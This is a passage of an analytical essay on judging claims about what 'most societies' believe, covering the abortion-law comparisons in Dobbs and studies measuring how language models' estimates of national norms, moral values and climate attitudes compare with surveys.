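Justices of the US Supreme Court encountered both problems when they compared countries' time limits on abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court had barred states from banning abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, now at about 23 or 24 weeks. Mississippi passed a law in 2018 banning most abortions after 15 weeks. The Court upheld that law and overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

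Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion reported a finding by Mississippi's legislature that only six countries besides the United States allowed "nontherapeutic or elective abortion-on-demand after the twentieth week of gestation". In a footnote, he named the six, cited a newspaper fact-check that called the claim "backed by data", and added two more countries from a newer list by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for legal abortion. Justice Scalia had made a similar point in *Roper*, with slightly different numbers. The three dissenters, Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, replied with other comparisons.

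| What the country has to have done | Countries besides the United States |
|---|---|
| Allowed elective abortion after 20 weeks, at the time of Mississippi's law | Six: Canada, China, the Netherlands, North Korea, Singapore and Vietnam |
| The same, on a list from 2021 | Eight: the six plus Iceland and Guinea-Bissau |
| Allowed abortion up to roughly the time set by *Roe* | "A number", including New Zealand, the Netherlands and Iceland |
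| Removed criminal limits at every stage of pregnancy | Canada |
| Expanded access to abortion in the previous 25 years | More than 50 |

All five rows can be true together. New Zealand, for example, is on the dissent's list but not the majority's. Its law allowed abortion on request up to 20 weeks, and after that only if a health professional considered it clinically appropriate. Whether New Zealand belongs depends on whether an abortion that requires this judgement still counts as "elective".

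The dissenters' main objection was that a time limit is only part of a rule. They wrote that most Western European countries restrict abortion after 12 to 14 weeks but often have liberal exceptions, including for a woman's physical or mental health. They added that these countries typically make early abortion easier to get, for instance by helping to pay for it. Mississippi's exceptions covered medical emergencies and severe fetal abnormalities. A woman 18 weeks pregnant whose mental health was at risk might therefore have been able to get a lawful abortion in a country with a 12-week limit but not in Mississippi, where the limit was 15 weeks.

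A defender of the majority could fairly answer that Mississippi's finding concerned elective abortions, which health exceptions by definition don't cover. The exceptions therefore don't make the count of six wrong, but they matter when somebody uses the count to argue that Mississippi's law was milder than Europe's, because that argument concerns the whole rule. Access can also be narrower than the law allows. Canada has no criminal time limit, but few of its clinics offer abortions late in pregnancy.

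The word "elective" raises a harder problem of deciding which laws are equivalent. In Great Britain at the time, up to 24 weeks, two doctors had to agree that continuing the pregnancy would involve a greater risk to the woman's physical or mental health than ending it. Doctors interpreted this test so broadly that it covered nearly all abortions. In the Netherlands, the law required an emergency that made abortion unavoidable, but in practice the woman judged that for herself. Neither law gave her a right to an abortion on request. The majority's list includes the Netherlands but not Britain. That is defensible because a doctor's approval is a real condition even when doctors seldom refuse it, but someone comparing how the laws worked in practice might well group the two countries together.

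Even limits stated in weeks must be converted before they can be compared. Mississippi's law counts from the first day of the woman's last period, about two weeks before conception, while France counts from conception. When France raised its limit from 12 weeks to 14 in March 2022, the new limit was 16 weeks by Mississippi's count, a week later than Mississippi's own. Federations are also difficult to compare. Australia is not on the list, though by 2022 its three most populous states all allowed abortion on request beyond 20 weeks.

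Both sides also overstated their evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts, who voted to uphold Mississippi's law but not to overrule *Roe*, wrote that apart from a handful of countries "the rest have coalesced around a 12–week line". This can be true only of countries that allow elective abortion, and in 2021 well over half of countries did not. The dissenters wrote that the majority had called the United States "an extreme outlier". The page they cited contains only the legislature's finding and the footnote, although Alito wrote elsewhere that other countries "almost uniformly eschew" a viability line. The dissenters also predicted that American states would "become international outliers" after the ruling. A state that banned nearly all abortions would be unusual among rich democracies and moving against the trend, but dozens of countries had laws about as strict. The figure of more than 50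 countries measures change. A country that adds a rape exception to a total ban has expanded access but is still stricter than Mississippi was.

Neither side's legal conclusion depended on these counts. The majority relied on American constitutional history, and the dissenters relied mainly on precedent and on women's liberty and equality.

### What a model would have to establish

Suppose a user asks a language model whether most countries ban abortion after 15 weeks. To answer properly, the model would first have to turn the question into a specific case, such as a healthy woman who is 17 weeks pregnant, counting from her last period, and wants an abortion for reasons unrelated to her health. It would then need to know whether she could lawfully have one in each country on a given date, and whose approval she would need, taking into account exceptions, regional differences and how doctors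 and officials apply the law. It would also need a consistent policy for cases like Britain's, where the usual result differs from the text of the law.

Few users need to see all this work, and some consensus claims, such as "Most countries do not allow elective abortion after 20 weeks", don't depend on the details. If the list of eight grew to include New Zealand, Britain, Australia and another twenty countries, it would still be far short of half the world's states. A model could check this by counting once under a strict definition and once under a generous one. If both counts give a majority, it can say "most" and briefly note what it counted. If only one does, the answer depends on the definition, and the model should tell the user so before giving any number.

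Models may have trouble with this because they learn from text, and two laws can be much more alike in wording than in results, as with "transparency" in Wisconsin and Shanghai. A model that relied on wording would group those two together and separate the two groups of countries that agree about the painting. English descriptions of foreign law may make the problem worse. Holl describes scholars who translate a foreign legal term with the nearest term from the reader's own system, sometimes even when no true equivalent exists, and warn the reader to treat it with caution. A model could easily learn the familiar term without the warning. But models also learn from court decisions, textbooks and news reports that describe results, so a capable model may be able to compare results rather than wording when a user asks about a concrete case.

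No published study seems to have tested this ability directly by asking models whether differently worded laws from many countries amount to the same rule and comparing their answers with those of lawyers from each country. Researchers could give a model the British and Dutch abortion laws as they stood in 2022, with the countries' names removed, and ask whether a healthy woman could get an abortion at 21 weeks under each. They could then name the countries, leave out the text of the laws, and ask again to find out whether the model knows both what the laws say and how doctors apply them.

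## Model estimates compared with surveys of named societies

In 2023, Ramezani and Xu examined whether English-language models' answers reflected how countries differ on contested issues such as divorce and homosexuality. According to *EvalMORAAL* (2025), they found only a moderate match between GPT-3's answers and two international surveys.

Surveys make this kind of test easier for opinions than for laws. Once pollsters have asked the same question in many countries, a researcher can ask a model to estimate each country's average answer and compare the estimates with the survey results. This tests estimates for named societies, so it doesn't directly show how a model would answer a question about "most societies". But errors in the estimates would carry over into a worldwide count built from them.

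### Three kinds of error

A single score may not show how a model's estimates for a set of societies are wrong. In an invented example, people in four societies have rated the same behaviour from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and two models have estimated the average rating in each society.

| | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society P | −1.5 | −1.25 | 0.5 |
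| Society Q | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Society R | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Society S | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Compression | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross-society correlation | | 1 | 0 |
| Level offset | | −0.5 | 0 |

Compression is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation in the survey. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. A value of 1 means that societies differ as much in the model's estimates as in the survey, and Model X's value of 0.5 means that they differ half as much. Lower values mean that the model makes societies look more alike.

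Cross-society correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the survey figures from one society to the next. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The level offset is the average difference between the estimates and the survey figures. On average, Model X rates the behaviour half a point less acceptable than survey respondents do.

Model Y's estimates have the right average and spread but are useless for telling the four societies apart. Model X gets both measures wrong, but its estimates correctly show whether people in S are more tolerant than people in P.

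### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most thorough test so far is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). Its human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios between July 2023 and May 2024. Each scenario pairs one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations, such as a party or a public park.

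The researchers asked four models to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to reply with only the average rating. They asked five times for each combination of society and scenario, or about 67,000 requests per model. GPT-5, which they tested first, underestimated the differences between societies. After seeing this, they publicly registered the prediction that the other three models would do the same, and all three did.

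| Model | Compression | Cross-society correlation | Correlation within a society | Level offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | −0.44 |

Societies differed less than half as much in the models' estimates as in the survey. Sampling noise explains little of this gap. Small samples scatter survey averages and make societies look more different than they are, so Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half and kept only the differences that both halves shared. After this correction, compression was between 0.47 and 0.54.

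The cross-society correlations are low. At a correlation of 0.3, a model's estimates account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation between societies. Depending on the model, between 49% and 66% of scenarios had correlations below 0.3. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the average correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The level offsets were all negative, so the models described people as stricter than they had said they were.

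Some compression is sensible, because a forecaster who knows little about Benin should guess something close to the world average. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the truth at 0.27 on average. At that correlation, squared errors are smallest when the spread of the estimates is 0.27 of the true spread, and GPT-5's was larger, at 0.49. Dividing the correlation by the compression gives about 0.55, so where GPT-5 puts one society a full point above another, the best guess is that the survey will show a difference of about half a point. For the other three models, the same division gives between 0.5 and 0.7. These figures are rough because they divide one average by another, but they are low enough that doubling a model's differences to make up for compression would make its estimates worse.

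All four models did far better at comparing scenarios within one society, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. This task requires a model to predict, for instance, that people in Brazil mind arguing at a party more than talking at one. Most such patterns hold from country to country, so a program that gave the same world averages for every society would probably score well within each one, but its compression would be zero.

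Eriksson and colleagues point to a study of American norms in which models estimated the average rating more accurately than most human participants did. But a user who tests a chatbot on their own country and finds it reliable has learned very little about whether it can accurately describe how Algeria differs from Saudi Arabia.

Within a society, the models exaggerated the contrasts between scenarios by a factor of 1.33 to 1.58, while shrinking the contrasts between societies, so they were not simply choosing numbers near the middle of the scale. The wording of the request made little difference. On a subset of 30 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the society, and separately replaced the scale with one from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 throughout. They can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or such requests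 fail to draw it out. GPT-5 and Gemini, which did some reasoning before every answer, had the two highest cross-society correlations, but four models that differ in many other ways are too few to show that the reasoning was responsible.

### Kissing, swearing and reading the newspaper

Correlations differed widely between behaviours. GPT-5's cross-society correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models did well and poorly on largely the same behaviours.

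Survey participants were asked what a person who disapproved of each behaviour would object to. Across the 15 behaviours, the share who answered that the behaviour was vulgar, and not that it was inconsiderate or made no sense, correlated at 0.88 with the models' accuracy. This share was a better predictor than the amount of disagreement between societies, which doesn't by itself explain why kissing was easier. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar conduct. This is plausible, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public and have no reason to mention newspapers. But 15 behaviours are a small basis for a general rule, and the researchers call their interpretation provisional.

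If this is right, the overall figures may understate how well models answer the questions people usually ask. Someone who wants to know what most societies think is more likely to ask about sex before marriage than about talking on a bus. Still, the highest correlation, 0.62 for kissing, leaves more than 60% of the variation between societies unexplained.

### Rich societies and the default answer

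Errors were smaller in more developed societies. After removing each society's level offset, Eriksson and colleagues compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. This pattern seems to arise because training text covers rich countries more thoroughly.

Most of this link between development and smaller model errors may have another cause. People in more developed societies tended to draw sharper contrasts, rating some scenarios very acceptable and others very unacceptable, and their pattern of ratings was usually closer to that of other societies. Because the models exaggerate contrasts everywhere, their errors are almost certain to be smaller where people draw strong contrasts. When the researchers adjusted for both features, most of the link with development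 disappeared, and for some models all of it did. They couldn't cleanly separate the explanations, because sharp contrasts and development are closely correlated.

Their regional figures also show no consistent advantage for Western societies. For each society, they measured how fully a model reproduced the differences between that society's ratings and the world average, with 1 meaning full recovery. The average was between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies, a group that includes all of Europe, and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian societies. The models made smaller errors about developed societies, but they did not capture more of what distinguishes Western societies from the world average.

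The models' Western tilt was clearer when the request named no society. The researchers asked each model to rate all 150 scenarios without saying whose opinion they wanted, then compared these default answers with the same model's estimates for the 90 named societies. The default answers were closest to the estimates for the United States in three models, and to those for Australia in Claude Opus 4.6, with the United States second. The American estimates differed from the default answers by 0.11 to 0.20 points, while the average of all 90 societies differed by 0.19 to 0.30 points. If default answers reflected a fair count of societies, one would expect them to be closer to the average than to the American estimates.

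The default answers resemble each model's own picture of the United States. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies' actual survey results by closeness to the default answers, the real United States came between fourth and 24th. Even a user who discounts a default answer as American would be wrong to treat it as a good account of American opinion. A model that gives an American-looking answer when nobody mentions a society might do better if a user explicitly asked about most societies. The researchers did not try that, which limits what the test shows about consensus claims.

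Asking in the local language helped a little. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the requests for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in a language used in the original survey. Cross-society correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12, and between 22% and 69% of the compression shortfall disappeared, depending on the model. But some of the added variation did not match the surveyed differences. In a smaller comparison of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, asking in the local language improved the match for two models but not for the other two. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

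The models were also poor at distinguishing current opinion from older opinion. An earlier survey had asked people in 26 of the same societies about 120 of the scenarios between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers could ask the models to estimate both present ratings and ratings from twenty years earlier. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini got the direction right for 65%, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. A model's estimate may therefore mix old and new opinion without any indication that it does.

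### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, PNAS, 2026) tested how language models estimate the moral values of people in different countries. The study used a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), 90,802 people in 48 countries had rated statements about these values from one to five. The researchers asked several of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. They repeated every request ten times and also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

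The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially outside the West. Dolan reports that the estimates were furthest from the survey in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, a conference summary by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), also singles out the Middle East.

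The models overestimated moral concern in the West, but their errors there were smaller than elsewhere. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

The researchers call this stereotyping, by analogy with people who think their own group more virtuous than outsiders. Compression, in which a model's estimates for all countries are pulled towards a common middle, could produce the same pattern. If people in Nigeria and Morocco gave higher ratings than people in Canada, compression would lower the Nigerian and Moroccan estimates and raise the Canadian one. A model could make that error because it lacked information about Africans, without being biased against them. Western countries with unusually high ratings could help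 distinguish the explanations, because compression would make a model underestimate those too, while favouritism towards the West would not.

People in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily than people elsewhere. A model might therefore judge Nigerian values correctly and still underestimate how many Nigerians would choose five on a five-point scale. The model would then fail as a replacement for the survey. But if a user wants to know whether Nigerians value loyalty more than Canadians do, the survey itself may exaggerate the difference.

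Dolan describes two further checks that supported the main result. In the first, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, then questioned the models in the local languages. The models again underestimated non-Western moral concern. In the second, the researchers used data from 63 countries and a different theory of morality, which concerns forms of cooperation such as family loyalty and returning favours. They found a similar pattern.

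### Climate attitudes in 125 countries

In January 2026, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They found a correlation of 0.77 between a Claude model's answers and survey data from 125 countries, and suggested that models could be an alternative to costly surveys in some places. Comparing this with the 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 might suggest that models estimate opinion on climate change far better than opinion on manners.

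The survey, part of the Gallup World Poll, asked 129,902 people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. It then asked how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. People in every country underestimated how many would. In the average country, about 70% said they would pay, but people believed that only 41% would, a gap of nearly 29 percentage points.

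To test whether a model could predict these gaps, Powdthavee and Geiger asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash what people in each country believed about others. Some versions of the prompt gave only the country's name. The version that produced the 0.77 also gave demographic, economic and climate figures and, crucially, the share of people in that country who had told Gallup they would pay.

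The surveyed gap is A − B, where A is the share of people who would pay and B is the share that people believe would pay. Powdthavee and Geiger calculated the model's gap as A − M, where M is the model's estimate of B. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore between two gaps that both include the same surveyed value of A, and the model had to estimate only M.

A model with no knowledge of any country shows how much this matters. If it gives the same M for all 125 countries, A − M rises and falls exactly with A, so the correlation between the two gaps is simply the correlation between A and A − B. The standard deviations across countries are 12.51 points for A, 7.40 for B and 8.65 for the gap, which is enough to work it out:

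covariance of A and B = (12.51² + 7.40² − 8.65²) / 2 ≈ 68.2

correlation of A with A − B = (12.51² − 68.2) / (12.51 × 8.65) ≈ 0.82

Guessing 41% for every country would have scored 0.82, better than Claude's 0.77. In the survey, the gap tends to be large where many people are willing to pay. The correlation reflects that pattern and is not evidence that Claude could tell one country's beliefs from another's.

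On 31 October 2026, PNAS Nexus published a revised version with the title changed to a question, *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. In it, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) withdrew the favourable conclusion and reported the correlation between M and B directly.

| Information given to the model | Claude | Llama | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
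| Name and share who would pay | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| All of the information | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Given only a country's name, the models could not tell countries apart. Adding its average age, income, inequality and temperature made no difference. The correlations rose only when the request included the share of people who would pay. That share correlates with B at 0.73 in the survey, so ranking countries by it alone would have worked at least as well as using any of the models.

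The models had looked better when judged by their average errors. Given only the country's name, Claude missed by 7.6 points on average, and the January version cited errors of this size as a sign of "meaningful predictive capacity". Guessing the survey's average of 41.3% for every country would have missed by only 5.4 points, and Claude missed by 5.1 even with all the information. The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, since nobody without the survey would know to guess 41.3%. Claude's error from the name alone does suggest that it had a rough idea of the worldwide level, but a low average error is easy to achieve when most countries' figures are close together.

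In July 2026, Powdthavee and Geiger added the test most relevant to anyone who wants to ask a chatbot about public opinion. They asked a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to estimate A itself from the other information about each country. Its estimates missed by 35 points on average and had almost no correlation with the survey figures (−0.05). Since the true figure averaged about 70%, most of the errors must have been underestimates. Survey participants had also guessed far too low about their compatriots, so the model may have learned a common misperception from what people write.

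The test supports only limited conclusions because the models were small and inexpensive, and the instructions told them to reason from the information supplied and not from memorised statistics or survey results. An ordinary user would never impose that restriction, but removing it does not seem to help much. When the researchers named the survey and invited the models to recall its figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 was still off by about eight points.

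### Why the results differ

If the 0.77 is set aside, the models' correlations are lower on climate (near zero) than on everyday norms (0.23 to 0.33), though both sets of requests supplied only the name of a society. The subject probably explains part of this gap, since people write a good deal about manners abroad and hardly anything about what Guineans believe other Guineans would pay to slow global warming. Eriksson and colleagues also used much larger and newer models. No study has put both sets of questions to the same models, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

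The choice of measure can matter even more. *EvalMORAAL* tested 20 models on 23 moral topics in 64 countries, and its best models reached a correlation of about 0.90 with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. If the correlation was calculated over all 1,357 pairs of country and topic at once, a model could raise its score by predicting which things people nearly everywhere condemn more than others. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, models scored above 0.8 on such general differences between topics but below 0.35 on differences between societies. Unless the correlation was calculated separately for each topic, 0.90 is not good evidence that a model can tell countries apart. If it was, the best models predict differences between countries much better for contested moral topics than for everyday behaviour, which would fit the results for kissing and flirting. The World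 Values Survey is also old, public and widely discussed, so its results may have been in the models' training data.

Supplying more information doesn't necessarily restore the differences between countries. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) had four models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 World Values Survey participants on a ten-point scale, using detailed profiles that included country, income, health, religion and political trust. After adjustment for personal characteristics, participants' average satisfaction by country ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and made Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe look only slightly less satisfied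 than average.

In the climate study, by contrast, one extra number helped a great deal because it was nearly the answer. A test that supplies survey data measures how well a model can work from evidence about a country. It can't show how the model will answer a user who asks about that country without supplying data.

### The people who answered the surveys

A mismatch between a model and a survey counts against the model only if the survey is accurate, and some of these surveys are weak. The Global Study of Everyday Norms used convenience samples. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Half of the averages are based on 54 ratings or fewer.

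Eriksson and colleagues give two reasons for trusting the differences between societies anyway. On three other questions in the same survey, their samples ranked societies much as nationally representative surveys did, with correlations of 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for equality between men and women, and 0.85 for belief in God. They also asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, and its average cross-society correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. They add that the averages for students alone almost exactly matched those for the full samples, but this is weaker evidence because students made up most of the full samples.

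This problem could distort the level offset more than the other measures. Students may well be more permissive than their parents. If so, a model that correctly estimated the opinion of a whole population would look too strict compared with a sample of students, and some of the negative offsets may not be errors. Compression, however, could be greater than it appears. If students from different countries resemble one another more than the general populations of those countries do, the real differences between societies are larger than the survey found, and the models underestimate them by even more.

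Zewail and colleagues collected their main data online and reweighted each country's answers to match its population by age and sex. Reweighting can't add people who never go online, and in poorer countries their views may differ quite a lot from those of people who do. The models' apparent errors in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa may therefore come partly from the survey.

Gallup's samples are the best of the three. It interviewed about a thousand people in each country, by telephone or in person, chosen to represent all adults except those in a few dangerous or remote areas. Models given only a country's name still did worst on this survey, so unrepresentative samples can't be the main reason that models and surveys disagree. The survey isn't perfect, though, because some people who tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income would not actually do it.

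## How errors about people and countries change the count

A claim that most societies accept a practice depends on two counts. The first turns the answers of people in each society into a single view for that society, and the second adds up the societies that accept the practice.

The first step, which reduces each society to its majority view, discards a lot of information. If 55% of people accept a practice in six of ten equally sized societies, and 10% accept it in the other four, then most societies accept it but only 37% of people do. Someone who knew only each society's majority view could not work out that 37%.

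### How people within a society divide

The count also depends on how people's answers are combined into a society's view. Eriksson and colleagues compared models with each society's average rating of a behaviour, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If 60% of people find a behaviour slightly inappropriate (−0.5) and 40% find it extremely appropriate (2.5), the average is 0.7, so the society appears to accept a behaviour that most of its members disapprove of.

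A model needs some information about how people divide to report a majority or an average properly. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this with 63 scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with someone's own preference. For example, a guest at a dinner in India might wait for the host or start while the food is hot. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They put the same questions to six models, most of them small.

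GPT-5.4-mini chose the majority's option most often. But a model can match every majority and still be far off on the percentages. If 70% of people would follow the custom in each scenario, a model that always follows it gets every majority right and every percentage wrong by 30 points. Qwen showed a similar pattern on questions about personal choice, where it often matched the majority but had one of the largest errors in the percentages.

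The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios people disagreed about. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios where human answers did. The highest correlation between model and human variation was 0.24.

The human participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Outsiders apparently saw a clearer rule. If outsiders wrote much of the text about a country, a model could learn their simpler version of its customs, though the study did not test this.

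Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models match human judgements best where people agree. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters had given an average of 32 verdicts per dilemma. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts as commenters had given on each dilemma, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the commenters' share.

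The models' shares were close to the commenters' where at least nine commenters in ten agreed. Where commenters split about evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, and a panel that combined the models was off by about 30. An error of 34 points on an even split means that a model gave one verdict, usually "acceptable", about 84% of the time.

Part of this pattern comes from how the error is measured. Two random groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided crowd would differ by about ten points, so some of the measured error is noise. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points where 95% of people agree and by 50 points on an even split, so good results on the easy dilemmas are weak evidence that a model understands public opinion. The commenters also belong to one English-language forum, and the models gave verdicts rather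 than estimates of how people would divide. A model might do better if asked for the percentage directly.

### Whether a society has one view

Some societies don't have a single view to report. Anthropologists check for this with cultural consensus theory, a method for testing whether respondents share one set of answers and estimating what those answers are. Romney, Weller and Batchelder designed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for researchers who don't know the correct answers to their questions or which informants to trust. In one of their examples, an anthropologist led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with everyone else also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggested that they knew more.

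The theory assumes that there is one set of correct answers for everyone, that informants answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Informant i knows any given answer with probability Dᵢ, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two informants, i and j, always match when both know the answer. When at least one is guessing, they match one time in L. The probability of a match is therefore

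M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Suppose three invented informants answer true-or-false questions, so L is 2. Ana and Ben match on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. The formula gives 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 for the products of each pair's competences. Ana's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so she knows 90% of the answers. Ben knows 80% and Carl 50%. The researcher has graded all three without an answer key, and can estimate the correct answers by giving Ana's responses the most weight.

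All of this requires the group to have a common set of answers. To check, researchers measure how closely each pair of respondents agrees, then calculate how much of that agreement the strongest shared pattern and the next strongest each explain. These amounts are called eigenvalues. If the first is more than three times the second, researchers usually conclude that the group shares one set of answers.

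Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, asked 392 Palestinians whether 60 statements about women's opportunities and violence against women were true. The ratio was 2.4, so they concluded that the group had no single shared view. Women alone just passed the threshold, at 3.02, though their agreement was weak. Men did not pass, even when the researchers split them into smaller groups. A simple majority count would still have produced an answer to nearly every statement, and a summary beginning "Palestinians in the West Bank believe" could have reported those answers without mentioning the disagreement.

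Cultural consensus theory works better for the names of plants than for morality, because it treats a person who departs from the common answer as less knowledgeable. Someone who thinks daughters should inherit equally may know exactly what the neighbours think and disagree with them. The West Bank questions mixed descriptions of what happens to women with judgements, such as whether equal custody is deserved.

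In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models. They had ten models answer World Values Survey questions for ten countries, using six versions of the instructions, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then separately estimated the consensus answers of the models and of the survey's human participants. The table shows five of their twelve subjects. Each cell gives the result for five ethnically diverse countries, then for five more homogeneous ones.

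| Subject | Share of questions with the same consensus answer | Strength of agreement, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.34 / 0.50 | −0.10 / −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.03 / −0.31 |

The last column compares models and people on how much of the variation in their answers a single shared pattern explains. The models agreed with one another more than people did on religion and corruption, where they mostly gave the same answers as people, and on science and technology, where they mostly gave different ones. On ethical values, the subject closest to the moral claims people ask chatbots about, the models matched the human consensus on at most half the questions and agreed with one another less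 than people did.

The extra agreement on other subjects is hard to interpret. The theory requires independent informants, but five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, two are versions of Llama, and one model's answers to six versions of a request are not independent of each other. The design therefore probably produced some of the agreement. The scores for different subjects are also only roughly comparable, because an exact match is harder on a ten-point scale than on a yes-or-no question.

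Simulated panels make this problem worse. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a single model played four people from each of 20 countries and judged 310 moral scenarios. The median ratio was 23.3 for one model and 22.2 for another, and every country passed the test for a shared view. The test was a reasonable check that the characters were not unrelated caricatures, but it gives almost no evidence about whether people in those countries agree, because one model wrote all four sets of answers. The same is true when a user asks a chatbot to imagine a panel of Nigerians and the panel agrees.

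### From societies to "most societies"

Working out what most societies believe from each society's view can go wrong even if every society has a clear view. Suppose that societies' average ratings of some behaviour follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and that a society accepts the behaviour if its average is above zero. The mean is invented, but the standard deviation is realistic. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested gave estimates with an average standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 across societies, less than half that of the survey data, which implies a true figure of roughly 0.6.

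The mean is half a standard deviation above zero (0.3 / 0.6), so 69% of a normal distribution lies above zero. Suppose a model makes the two errors measured in GPT-5, with the compression rounded to 0.5 and a level offset of −0.32.

| Error in the estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of societies that seem to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 69% |
| Compression only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 84% |
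| Level offset only | −0.02 | 0.60 | 49% |
| Both | −0.02 | 0.30 | 47% |

Compression alone exaggerates the majority and can't reverse it in this example, because it pulls societies towards a mean that is already on the accepting side. The offset reverses the majority by moving the mean just below zero, and compression then makes the false majority slightly larger.

GPT-5's offset of −0.32 is an average over 150 scenarios, so its offset for any one behaviour could be larger, smaller or positive. The example shows only that errors of a realistic size are enough to change the answer. How much they matter depends on how closely societies are divided. With the same two errors and different true means, the results are:

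| True mean | Societies that accept | Societies that seem to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 97% |

A model can be quite inaccurate and still report the right majority when nearly all societies agree, but the same errors can turn a narrow majority into a large one for the other side when societies are closely divided. At a true mean of 0.6, the errors almost cancel, so the model gives nearly the right percentage by luck.

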